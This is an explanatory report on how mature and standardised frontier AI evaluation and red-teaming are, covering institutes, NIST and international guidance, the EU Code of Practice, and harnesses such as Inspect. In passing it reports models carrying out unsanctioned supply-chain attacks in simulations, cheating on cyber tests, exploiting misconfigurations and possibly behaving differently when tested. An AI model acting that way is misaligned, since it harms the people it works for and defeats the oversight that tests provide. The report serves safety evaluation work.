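# How Mature and Standardised Are the Evaluation and Red-Teaming of Frontier AI?

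## What evaluation infrastructure is and what it is for

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. The term covers the tasks, the test conditions, the scoring and the report. Developers, government institutes and outside organisations run evaluations on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), mainly to find out whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, and whether it acts in ways its operators did not ask for. Evaluation infrastructure is what many of these tests share: agreed methods, data for checking that the tests work, common software, and a way to correct faulty tests.

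Car safety has an infrastructure of this kind. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. AP contrasted this with AI in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reporting that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) act in the real world. In October 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

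### Kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures the best performance testers can get from a model. One example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built to test whether a model could break in without human help. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

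A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Capability and propensity results call for different responses. A developer that finds strong hacking ability might train the model to refuse hacking requests from the public. One that finds the model lying, or doing things nobody assigned, might disclose the behaviour or postpone the release, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

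Testers also differ in method. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare models. For example, DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and the best models get about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Red-teaming is adversarial probing for failures and weak safeguards. A chemist might, for instance, spend a day rewording a refused request until the model answers it. Red-teamers are good at discovering new problems, and a benchmark can then measure how common those problems are, as the industry's Frontier Model Forum describes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

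### Who runs the tests and who uses them

Developers do much of the testing themselves. The field outside them is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR he estimates that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. The nonprofits include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which is prominent in the field, and SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities. Scale AI and other companies build tests for sale or in partnership with governments, and academics design and criticise evaluations.

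Evaluation results are used most directly to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy that METR studied for the original 2024 edition used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for instance in helping to develop biological weapons, at which a company commits to stronger precautions. Such a policy works only if tests can accurately measure whether a model has reached a threshold.

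Governments also use evaluation results. NIST, the federal measurement and standards agency that houses the US centre, says the centre has an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. After Zero Energy, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

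### The government institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The British institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The autumn 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*.

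The American institute has had three names. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its role looked largely unchanged, as FedScoop noted in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By 12 October, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anything published under the name CAISI comes from the same body.

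CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations of national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). But AP found in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and that officials there had recently been told to report informally to the White House. AP also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems too strong, because on 24 November the centre released a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices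 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Since August, Congress had been asking more narrowly about the centre's missing reports on how safely particular systems performed.

In November 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK is its coordinator for 2026, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

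### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a new model, and a government institute has agreed to test it. The evaluators want to know whether the model could take over a mid-sized company's network on its own, and they find that it succeeds in three runs out of ten. Most of the faults that could make this result unreliable occur in real evaluations.

The first of them can arise when evaluators choose the question. Ideally, they start from a risk model, an account of how a given ability would lead to harm. AISI set itself the long-term goal of defining in advance which results count as crossing a threshold. Without that definition, different readers can find a result of three in ten reassuring or alarming. Evaluators may also have picked the wrong threat, since a model that attacks alone poses a different danger from one that makes a mediocre human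 hacker much better. Testers call the second effect uplift and measure it with controlled trials, in which one group has the model and another has, say, only web search. AISI did not measure uplift in Zero Energy.

The evaluators then write forty "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target computer, and build one cyber range, a simulated network to break into. The challenges raise a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers claim. If solutions to similar puzzles are widely available online, a high score may reflect memory more than hacking skill. Coverage also matters. AISI found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

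Results from the range may not hold outside it, which is a problem of external validity. Help Net Security reported that Zero Energy had no human defenders, cloud identity services or real users, and that AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections because it ran badly on simulated machines. These differences call for caution in applying the result to real companies. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test could therefore overstate or understate the threat to real companies, and nobody has worked out which error is larger.

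To run the tasks, evaluators need a harness, which is software that gives the model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores it. AISI's Inspect is an open-source example. In the imagined test, the harness gives the model a Linux machine with standard attack tools, passes its commands to the network, returns the output and stops at a set limit. Small mistakes in the setup can change the result. In Zero Energy, a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal services directly, when AISI had intended them to break into the outer machines first. An infrastructure fault also cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs. AISI left that run out and reported success in all eleven completed runs, as Mathur recounts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Leaving it out was reasonable, but another evaluator might have reported eleven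 successes out of twelve.

Results also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. One such tool is a notes file that helps the model keep track of a long attack. The developer often also supplies a version with safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal could look like inability. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), so a cap of 50 million would have cut off at least half of its successful runs. Evaluators will overestimate a model, however, if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

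An automatic check can confirm that a model obtained the administrator's password data in a break-in test, but it can miss cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test set-up. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave AP the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake on the way, which only someone who examines all the steps will catch. Another language model usually grades written answers against an expert's marking guide, so the evaluators also have to compare its grades with human ones.

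Ten runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the runs are independent, three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The figure also means little without a baseline. If professional testers given the same network and time succeed in one attempt out of ten, three out of ten is a striking result.

A score of ten out of ten would have created a different problem, saturation, in which leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but cost still does, with a median of $168 per solve for the newer model and $429 for the older.

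The evaluators then write their report, but readers can misread even a careful one. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which may be the time of its fastest run, while Help Net Security gave a median of 15.4 hours. Mathur called the network "weakly defended", but AISI used that description for an earlier, easier range. A report that gave only the score, "three out of ten", would be easier to misread, because readers could not tell whether the safeguards were off, how large the budget was or how many runs had crashed.

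Finally, the developer compares the figure with its threshold and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards and have them tested, or wait. The worst mistake here is to treat the result as the most the model can do. AISI described its Zero Energy findings as a floor, and the same caution applies to the result of three out of ten, since a determined attacker can spend longer than three weeks. Evaluators also have limited time. AISI estimated in 2024 that automated tests take a few days, tests with manual work one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming or human trials several weeks. It did not know how well results from the quick tests predict results from the slow ones.

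### The four parts of the infrastructure

A careful team can catch some of these faults alone. For the rest it needs things that outlast a single test.

Shared standards specify what a tester must do and report, and they should be judged by whether they have been agreed. Without them, two institutes could each publish a score of "three out of ten" using different budgets and different rules for crashed runs, and nobody could compare the results. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what goes into their reports. The international network completed its first best-practice document only in July 2026 (AISI, 2026).

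Validation data are evidence of whether a test works. They include the human baseline, the expert grades used to check an automatic grader, repeat runs, and eventually the outcomes of real attacks. They are needed because a team can follow an agreed procedure exactly and still use a quiz that measures memory instead of the intended ability.

Evaluation tooling includes harnesses, log formats and test environments, and it should be judged by whether others can use it to repeat a test. AISI has shared much of its software for other organisations to build on, and in June 2026 it published a guide meant even for a lone researcher running a first evaluation. But repeating a test doesn't prove the result is right, because ten teams that use the same cyber range with the same faulty router will all get the same wrong result. Evaluators also have reasons to keep tests secret, which makes them harder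 to repeat. Future models can be trained on published tasks, and published methods can help people reproduce a dangerous capability.

The last part is the feedback loop, a route by which failures found in testing or in use lead to changes in later tests. For Zero Energy, AISI has said it will strengthen the network's isolation and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, according to Mathur. In that case the people who found the fault also owned the test, but when an outsider finds the fault, or it comes to light only after release, someone has to report it to whoever writes the next test.

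## Standards and guidance: what the documents require

Published standards are the easiest part of this infrastructure to inspect. They record what a group of people agreed evaluators should do. Only other evidence can show whether evaluators do it and whether doing it makes their results more accurate.

The word "standard" is used for both formal standards and guidance. Formal standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national committees negotiate until they reach consensus. Most documents on frontier AI evaluation are guidance, which an agency or association writes and evaluators are free to ignore. Among the main texts, only a European code of practice is directly connected to a law.

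### Who wrote the main documents and who has to follow them

The US centre at NIST released its main text, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), as a draft on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and meant for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, including companies that deploy someone else's model. The draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The centre took comments until 31 March. It asked, among other things, which of the practices were already established and which were still emerging, so there was not yet a settled body of practice to write down. NIST appears not to have published a final version since.

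The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that the UK coordinates, published the second text, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It covers automated evaluations of large language models, in which software or another model grades the answers. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators, particularly new ones running tests that other people have built. It is not binding, but nine countries and the European Union belong to the Network, so it is the closest thing the field has to an agreement between governments on method. It refers readers to NIST's unfinished draft for detail at almost every step.

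The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, publishes issue briefs and technical reports on how companies assess dangerous capabilities, but these do not bind its members. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* called the metrology of AI safety (the science of measuring it) "still relatively immature". This admission carries some weight because the Forum's members have an interest in presenting their tests as sound.

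The EU's AI Act has more force. It obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in final form in July 2025, gives those developers a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show this some other way.

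Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out the evaluation rules and also covers elicitation, evaluation team staffing and independent outside testing. Evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the Network notes. Internal validity means that the result is correct for the test setting, without errors such as a leaked answer key. Reproducibility means that another team with the same materials would get the same result.

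External validity is much harder to demonstrate than the other two. A company can check reproducibility by having someone rerun the test, but to show that a score on a bioweapons test predicts real-world harm, it would need data on outcomes that everybody is trying to prevent. A model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested. The Network says that measuring this effect is an open research problem when the model's output doesn't mention being tested. Companies therefore have a legal reason to demonstrate external validity, but the institutes do not yet know how to establish it.

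### The Network's procedure, step by step

The Network document is detailed enough to apply to an example. Suppose an outside evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help a graduate student troubleshoot failed virology experiments, and has found a public benchmark of 200 questions on the subject.

The evaluator first writes down the objective of the test, such as comparing several models or judging one model's potential for misuse. The objective affects later choices. For example, an average score suits a question about typical performance, while a question about risk may call for a worst-case figure.

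The evaluator should next define the construct, the specific ability the test should measure. The Network wants a precise definition with its exclusions stated. "Virology knowledge" would be too loose, and "finding the error in a written laboratory protocol" is closer. If the ability has parts, such as recalling facts and interpreting an image, the evaluator should measure them separately. The evaluator also has to explain why the chosen questions test this ability, compare the benchmark with similar ones, consider using human or AI baselines and discuss the benchmark's limitations.

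The evaluator then checks whether the benchmark is good enough to use. The Network advises reading the questions by hand where possible and asking whether the test is already saturated. The evaluator also considers whether the questions are varied and numerous enough to support a conclusion, and whether the model could have seen them in training. Keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk, but it is usually too late to do that for a public benchmark.

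At this stage the Network also warns that evaluators who want automatic grading will tend to choose abilities that a machine can grade. In the virology case, multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a student with a failed experiment needs open-ended advice. The Network therefore wants evaluators to justify any decision to grade automatically and to check the automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample.

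The protocol comes next. It specifies which questions to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the answers. The Network says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ, because an evaluator looking for each model's best performance may have to word the questions differently for each. This is sensible, but if two models received different prompts, part of the gap between their scores may come from how much effort the evaluator put into each.

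The document is most specific about elicitation. The Network says one of the most common and consequential mistakes is tuning prompts on the same questions that later produce the final score. Its remedy is to split the questions into three non-overlapping groups: two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% kept unseen until the final run.

With 200 questions, the evaluator might use 4 for experiments, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. If the model gets 60% of those 50 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, compared with about 53% to 67% for the same score on all 200. The split removes a bias but doubles the margin of error. However, the Network says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark could reasonably tune on 50 questions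 and keep 150 for scoring, which would make the interval nearly as narrow as with all 200.

The evaluator also has to record settings that a reader of the final score would never see:

- **Sampling settings.** These control how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Answers can vary between runs even with randomness set to zero, because of how providers batch requests.
- **Reasoning effort.** More effort usually raises scores and costs more.
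- **The provider.** Companies that host the same model may run a compressed version or allow shorter inputs, and its abilities can differ materially as a result.
- **Safeguards.** The evaluator states whether they were on or off and why, along with any methods used to get past them.

The way evaluators combine repeated attempts matters at least as much. If a model answers each question correctly one time in five and gets ten attempts at each, its average score is 20%. Under a rule called pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, the expected score on the same transcripts is 1 − (1 − 0.2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. If the evaluator instead requires a correct answer in more than half of the ten attempts, the expected score is below 1%. Pass@k might suit an evaluation concerned with an attacker who can check each answer and try again, while the majority rule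 might suit one concerned with a user who cannot. The Network does not prescribe a rule, but asks evaluators to choose one that fits the construct and to report which they used.

The advice for running the test is mostly good software practice. Evaluators should number each version of the test, start with small runs to catch bugs, and keep complete logs of the model's answers and the automatic grader's decisions. The Network points out that these logs may be impossible to interpret later without the model version, the provider and the exact code.

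Evaluators should debug throughout the evaluation by reading transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs, to find misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. They should also look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online. They can use another model to scan for cheating if they check its findings against human judgements.

To find out whether a provider is serving a damaged version of a model, the Network suggests checking whether results on the small exploratory set roughly match the developer's published scores. With only five questions, this check will reveal garbled output but cannot distinguish a model that gets 80% right from one that gets 60%. It also encourages evaluators to investigate results that disagree with the developer's and accept results that agree, so it would miss an error that both parties share.

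Evaluators following the document must justify and record many choices, but it rarely specifies what to choose. Apart from the data splits, it sets almost no numbers. It does not specify how many attempts to give each question, how closely an automatic grader must agree with human graders, or what score counts as saturation. Two evaluators could follow every step and still publish different results for the same model. Readers could see why the results differ, which is a real improvement on unexplained scores, but the process is still much less standardised than car-safety testing, in which every laboratory runs the same crash test.

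The Network also does not say which steps an evaluator should drop when money is short. This matters because the guidance is meant for outside evaluators, who often have small budgets. The French institute has since suggested an answer in an essay. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises evaluators to work out first which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, and then to begin with light tests.

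### What the Network left out

The document does not cover much of the testing behind release decisions. The Network excludes red-teaming, propensity evaluations, tests of AI agents, human uplift studies, assessments that need experts to judge professional-level work, and "open-world" evaluations, an emerging kind of test. Building new tests and interpreting results are also out of scope.

AISI's simulated company network, Zero Energy, would fall outside the document's scope because it tests an agent and because AISI built it from scratch. Many of the document's practices would help anyway, as the Network says of agent tests in general. But AISI would still have to decide how to isolate the simulated network, which tools to give the model and how to count a crashed run, which are the choices that caused trouble in Zero Energy.

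For agents, the Network refers readers to the NIST draft, a protocol from METR and two academic papers, and for uplift it refers them to suggestions from the research organisation RAND. It names no source for red-teaming or propensity tests. The omission of propensity is awkward because propensity results are also relevant to release decisions.

Other texts fill some of the gaps. NIST AI 800-2 has a section on analysing and reporting results, and the US centre's November 2026 draft covers uplift, another excluded subject. STREAM and Evaluation Cards deal with reporting, AEF-1 covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work, and a UK code standard covers how to program evaluations. The AI Security Institute says Network members plan further best practices, with particular attention to agents. Singapore's institute has already written about testing whole AI systems rather than models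 alone. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods while withholding dangerous details, such as chemical weapons data. Each of these two pieces comes from a single institute and lacks the standing of the agreed document.

NIST has been moving towards tests that each organisation designs for its own needs. In August 2026 it released a draft TEVV-Athlon Framework (NIST AI 200-2) and took comments until 6 October (NIST, 2026). The draft describes a four-stage method for building customised assessments in place of one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This could make tests more relevant to, say, a hospital choosing a system for its patients, but it will do little to make the hospital's results comparable with those of other organisations.

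American agencies have written more concretely about the dangers of testing itself. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists measures such as single-use infrastructure and strict limits on which network addresses an agent can reach. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the practices build on NIST's existing framework for responding to cybersecurity incidents. The agencies could be this specific partly because they were adapting an established discipline, and propensity testing has no equivalent to draw on.

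### From a NIST draft to an international standard

None of these American texts is a formal standard. NIST is trying to produce one through a separate project called "zero drafts", which it announced in March 2025. The project is meant to give standards committees a thorough draft at the start so that they can reach agreement sooner. One of its two pilot topics is AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification is checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation is checking whether it suits its intended use.

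NIST first publishes an outline and collects comments, then writes a full draft and revises it after further rounds of comment. It will submit the testing draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. That committee can propose it as a new project to SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). If SC 42 accepts, its members negotiate the text. NIST acknowledges in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) that from then on it will have no more influence than any other contributor to a national delegation.

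NIST took comments on its outline for the testing draft until 12 September 2025, but at the end of July 2026 the project page still listed only an outline from NIST. The other pilot topic, public documentation of models and datasets, reached a full public draft that month. ISO's normal schedules allow 18 to 36 months from a project's approval to publication. Even if NIST submitted a testing draft in early 2027 and SC 42 took it up at once, a standard would probably appear between mid-2028 and early 2030.

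The planned standard would also include little detail on how to run particular tests. NIST proposes a high-level framework to help organisations set objectives, turn them into requirements and choose methods. Specific methods would mostly be listed in a catalogue in an appendix, which NIST describes as a necessarily incomplete catalogue. According to the outline, evaluators cannot generally prove that a large model will behave as specified, many findings will be probabilistic, and results can go out of date as a system or its surroundings change. Reports should therefore explain what the evaluators could not measure and the reasons for their choices.

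Much of the work is on vocabulary, which the field needs. NIST uses "evaluation" as the broad term and "testing" for one strictly specified, repeatable method within it. By these definitions, a chemist who spends a day improvising ways around a model's refusals is evaluating the model but not testing it. The Network uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks given to a model, which it notes others call a benchmark. NIST also complains that people in AI use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with each other and with other fields, so two companies that both report red-teaming a model may have done quite different things.

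SC 42 has its own series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, and NIST wants its framework to fit with the committee's existing work. The series includes a 2025 overview that applies general software-testing standards to AI, and SC 42 was also developing a part on red-teaming that year. The overview is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or agreement on a full standard is some way off.

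The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. Their work mainly concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it offers limited help to someone testing a frontier model for hacking ability. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard replaces it.

### The dispute over timing

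Governments, developers and standards bodies disagree about whether the field knows enough to write firm rules now. The AI Security Institute expects agreement between institutes to improve comparability, which is one reason to write such rules. NIST reports that people who advised it on its standards work stressed speed, partly to stop governance frameworks from fragmenting. They also wanted a wider range of experts involved, and NIST notes that doing both at once is especially hard.

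Lawmakers also need standards because auditors must have something to audit against. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed that NIST write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers could release the models covered only after an independent audit confirmed that they met the standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). The EU has already passed a law of this kind, the AI Act. It refers to standardised protocols, so a shortage of them leaves regulators and companies to argue over what counts as the state of the art.

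The main argument for waiting is that a standard written too early would lock in weak methods. NIST kept its own proposal general for this reason, saying that the field was developing too rapidly for a specific or technical standard. Models solved Zero Energy on its first use, so a standard that required it would have been obsolete on publication. Test settings can also become outdated, because a token limit that was generous for older models could make a newer one look much less dangerous than it is.

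The British government has taken an intermediate approach. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out how the institute would contribute. The institute wants to help developers and others establish best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards, but it does not seek to mandate requirements. It argues that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that risks now emerge earlier, during a model's development.

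There is a good case for this order, because evaluators can try out a practice and drop it if it fails, whereas changing a formal standard means reopening a negotiation. But a developer can decline to follow a recommended practice it dislikes.

The two sides disagree more about some kinds of rules than others. Rules about procedure go out of date slowly, because evaluators will still need to keep logs, hold back questions for the final score and report how many attempts they allowed, whatever models exist in 2030. The argument about weak methods gives little reason to delay these rules, and the Network has already agreed on many of them. The argument is much stronger against rules that name a particular test, budget or passing score.

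A law like Cantwell's would need those rules. An auditor can confirm that a company kept its logs without learning whether the model is safe to release. To refuse a release, the auditor needs a threshold and an accurate test of whether the model crosses it, which NIST considers too unsettled to standardise. A legislature could require good procedure and full disclosure today, but a legal pass mark would have to rely on tests whose external validity nobody has shown.

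Companies may write the rules before governments do. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that they were considering a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American brokers. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

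In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report, 李 (2026) writes that the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself, which could duplicate the US centre's work. They did not expect to include Meta or the many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers who have no part in writing its rules.

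These companies have more experience of testing frontier models than almost anyone, and could probably agree on detailed methods faster than an ISO committee. But they would also be setting the tests for their own products and accrediting the people who check them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If Meta stays out, one of the largest developers could still test by its own rules, however detailed the body's standard is.

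## Shared software, log formats and test environments

Software can spread faster than a written standard because evaluators can adopt it without waiting for a committee. It is also easier to check, since anyone can read an open-source harness's code, list of fixed bugs and rules for contributors.

### How a harness works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, its evaluation harness, in 2024 and now develops it with an outside partner, Meridian Labs. The *Inspect* documentation introduces the harness with a small example based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to test whether a person understands that others can hold false beliefs.

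The evaluator starts with a dataset, a table that pairs each question with its correct answer or grading guidance. In one row, Jackson and Chloe enter a hall while some boots are in the bathtub. Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. The question is where the boots were at the beginning, and the correct answer is "bathtub".

A solver then produces the model's answer. The simplest solver sends the question to the model and collects the reply. The solver in AISI's example has the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. Much of elicitation happens at this step, because changing the solver can change the score even when the questions stay the same.

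Finally, a scorer compares the answer with the correct one. Matching text is enough for single-word answers, but models tend to reply to these questions at length, so the example uses another model as the grader. In Inspect, the dataset, solver and scorer together make up a "task". Once evaluators have written a task, they can run it on another company's model by changing little more than the model name in the command.

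A hacking test needs a more elaborate solver called an agent, which lets the model repeatedly run commands and edit files until it finishes or reaches a limit. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that protects the evaluator's own machines. The isolation works only if the sandbox is configured correctly, and in 2026 several developers found that they had mistakenly connected test environments to the internet. Evaluators can also set rules for approving a model's tool calls before the harness carries them out. A person can attempt the same computing tasks through Inspect, which gives evaluators a human baseline under similar conditions.

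Inspect logs every run, and a viewer lets the evaluator read the log question by question. If a model scores zero on a hacking test, the log can show whether the model missed the vulnerability or its tools crashed at the first command, which a table of scores would not show.

### Who uses Inspect, and what other harnesses do

AISI requires Inspect for every test that outsiders submit to its suite on autonomous systems. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, adopted Inspect after finding it "quite painful" to convert its tests into the frameworks its partners used. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo said it hoped the field would settle on Inspect as the default for sharing tests.

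Several other harnesses remain in use. EleutherAI, a research nonprofit, maintains lm-eval-harness, which mainly runs fixed sets of questions. It often scores a multiple-choice question by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability, without asking for a written answer. This is quick on models that researchers can download, but many commercial services don't provide the probabilities. A model can also assign the highest probability to option B but write C when given room to reason, so two harnesses can score it differently on the same question.

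Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) tests many models on the same scenarios and reports several measures for each, such as accuracy, robustness and toxicity. Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese AI company of that name) combines benchmarks with red-teaming tools and is meant largely for people who build applications on models.

### Keeping a shared collection in order

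A harness will run a badly made test as readily as a good one, so the people who maintain shared collections need rules for what goes in. AISI wrote a detailed set while it was still the AI Safety Institute. In *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, Black, Arbeid and colleagues list what a contributor must supply:

- **Evidence that the test can be passed.** The contributor includes an Inspect log in which a frontier model or a person completes at least one sample, and one for each category if the test has several.
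- **A manual check of the logs.** The contributor runs the test on a frontier model and looks for connection errors, broken tools and other faults that could make the model look weaker than it is.
- **Tests of the code.** Every custom tool or scorer needs its own test, and so does any step that downloads outside data.
- **Automatic scoring.** No step may need a human grader.
- **A canary string.** This is a unique sequence of characters in the test's files. If it later turns up in a model's training data, the test has probably leaked.

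AISI reviews each submission and maintains those it accepts. The submission requirements would catch many of the faults that spoil a run, but requiring a solution log for only one sample is a low bar. In a test with fifty samples, the other forty-nine could still be impossible. The ban on human grading excludes some tests that depend on expert judgement, such as judging whether a long research plan would work.

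Black and colleagues recommend, but do not require, the practices most relevant to construct validity. They advise contributors to measure one capability at a time and to ask an expert how they would do the task, since experts often have tools that make it easier. They discourage having a model rate answers numerically, because such ratings have known accuracy and bias problems. They also want some confidence that models won't saturate the test for 12 to 24 months. Separating requirements from recommendations this way is practical, because a reviewer can confirm in minutes that a log file exists but cannot easily confirm that a test measures the right thing.

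Inspect Evals is a much larger public collection, which AISI started in 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described a first batch of dozens of tests, from mathematics to cybersecurity. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* funding proposal explains that before the collection existed, people who wanted to run a published test often had to use unmaintained research code.

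In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) described their first eight months of maintaining the repository, which held more than 70 tests contributed by volunteers. They found that even discovering and choosing tests was hard, because researchers publish new ones quickly and no central list exists. They organised volunteers into cohorts and set up quality checks so that others could reproduce the results. They also developed statistical methods for deciding how to repeat questions and for comparing models with a stated margin of uncertainty. They concluded that evaluation needs specialised infrastructure beyond what ordinary software projects use.

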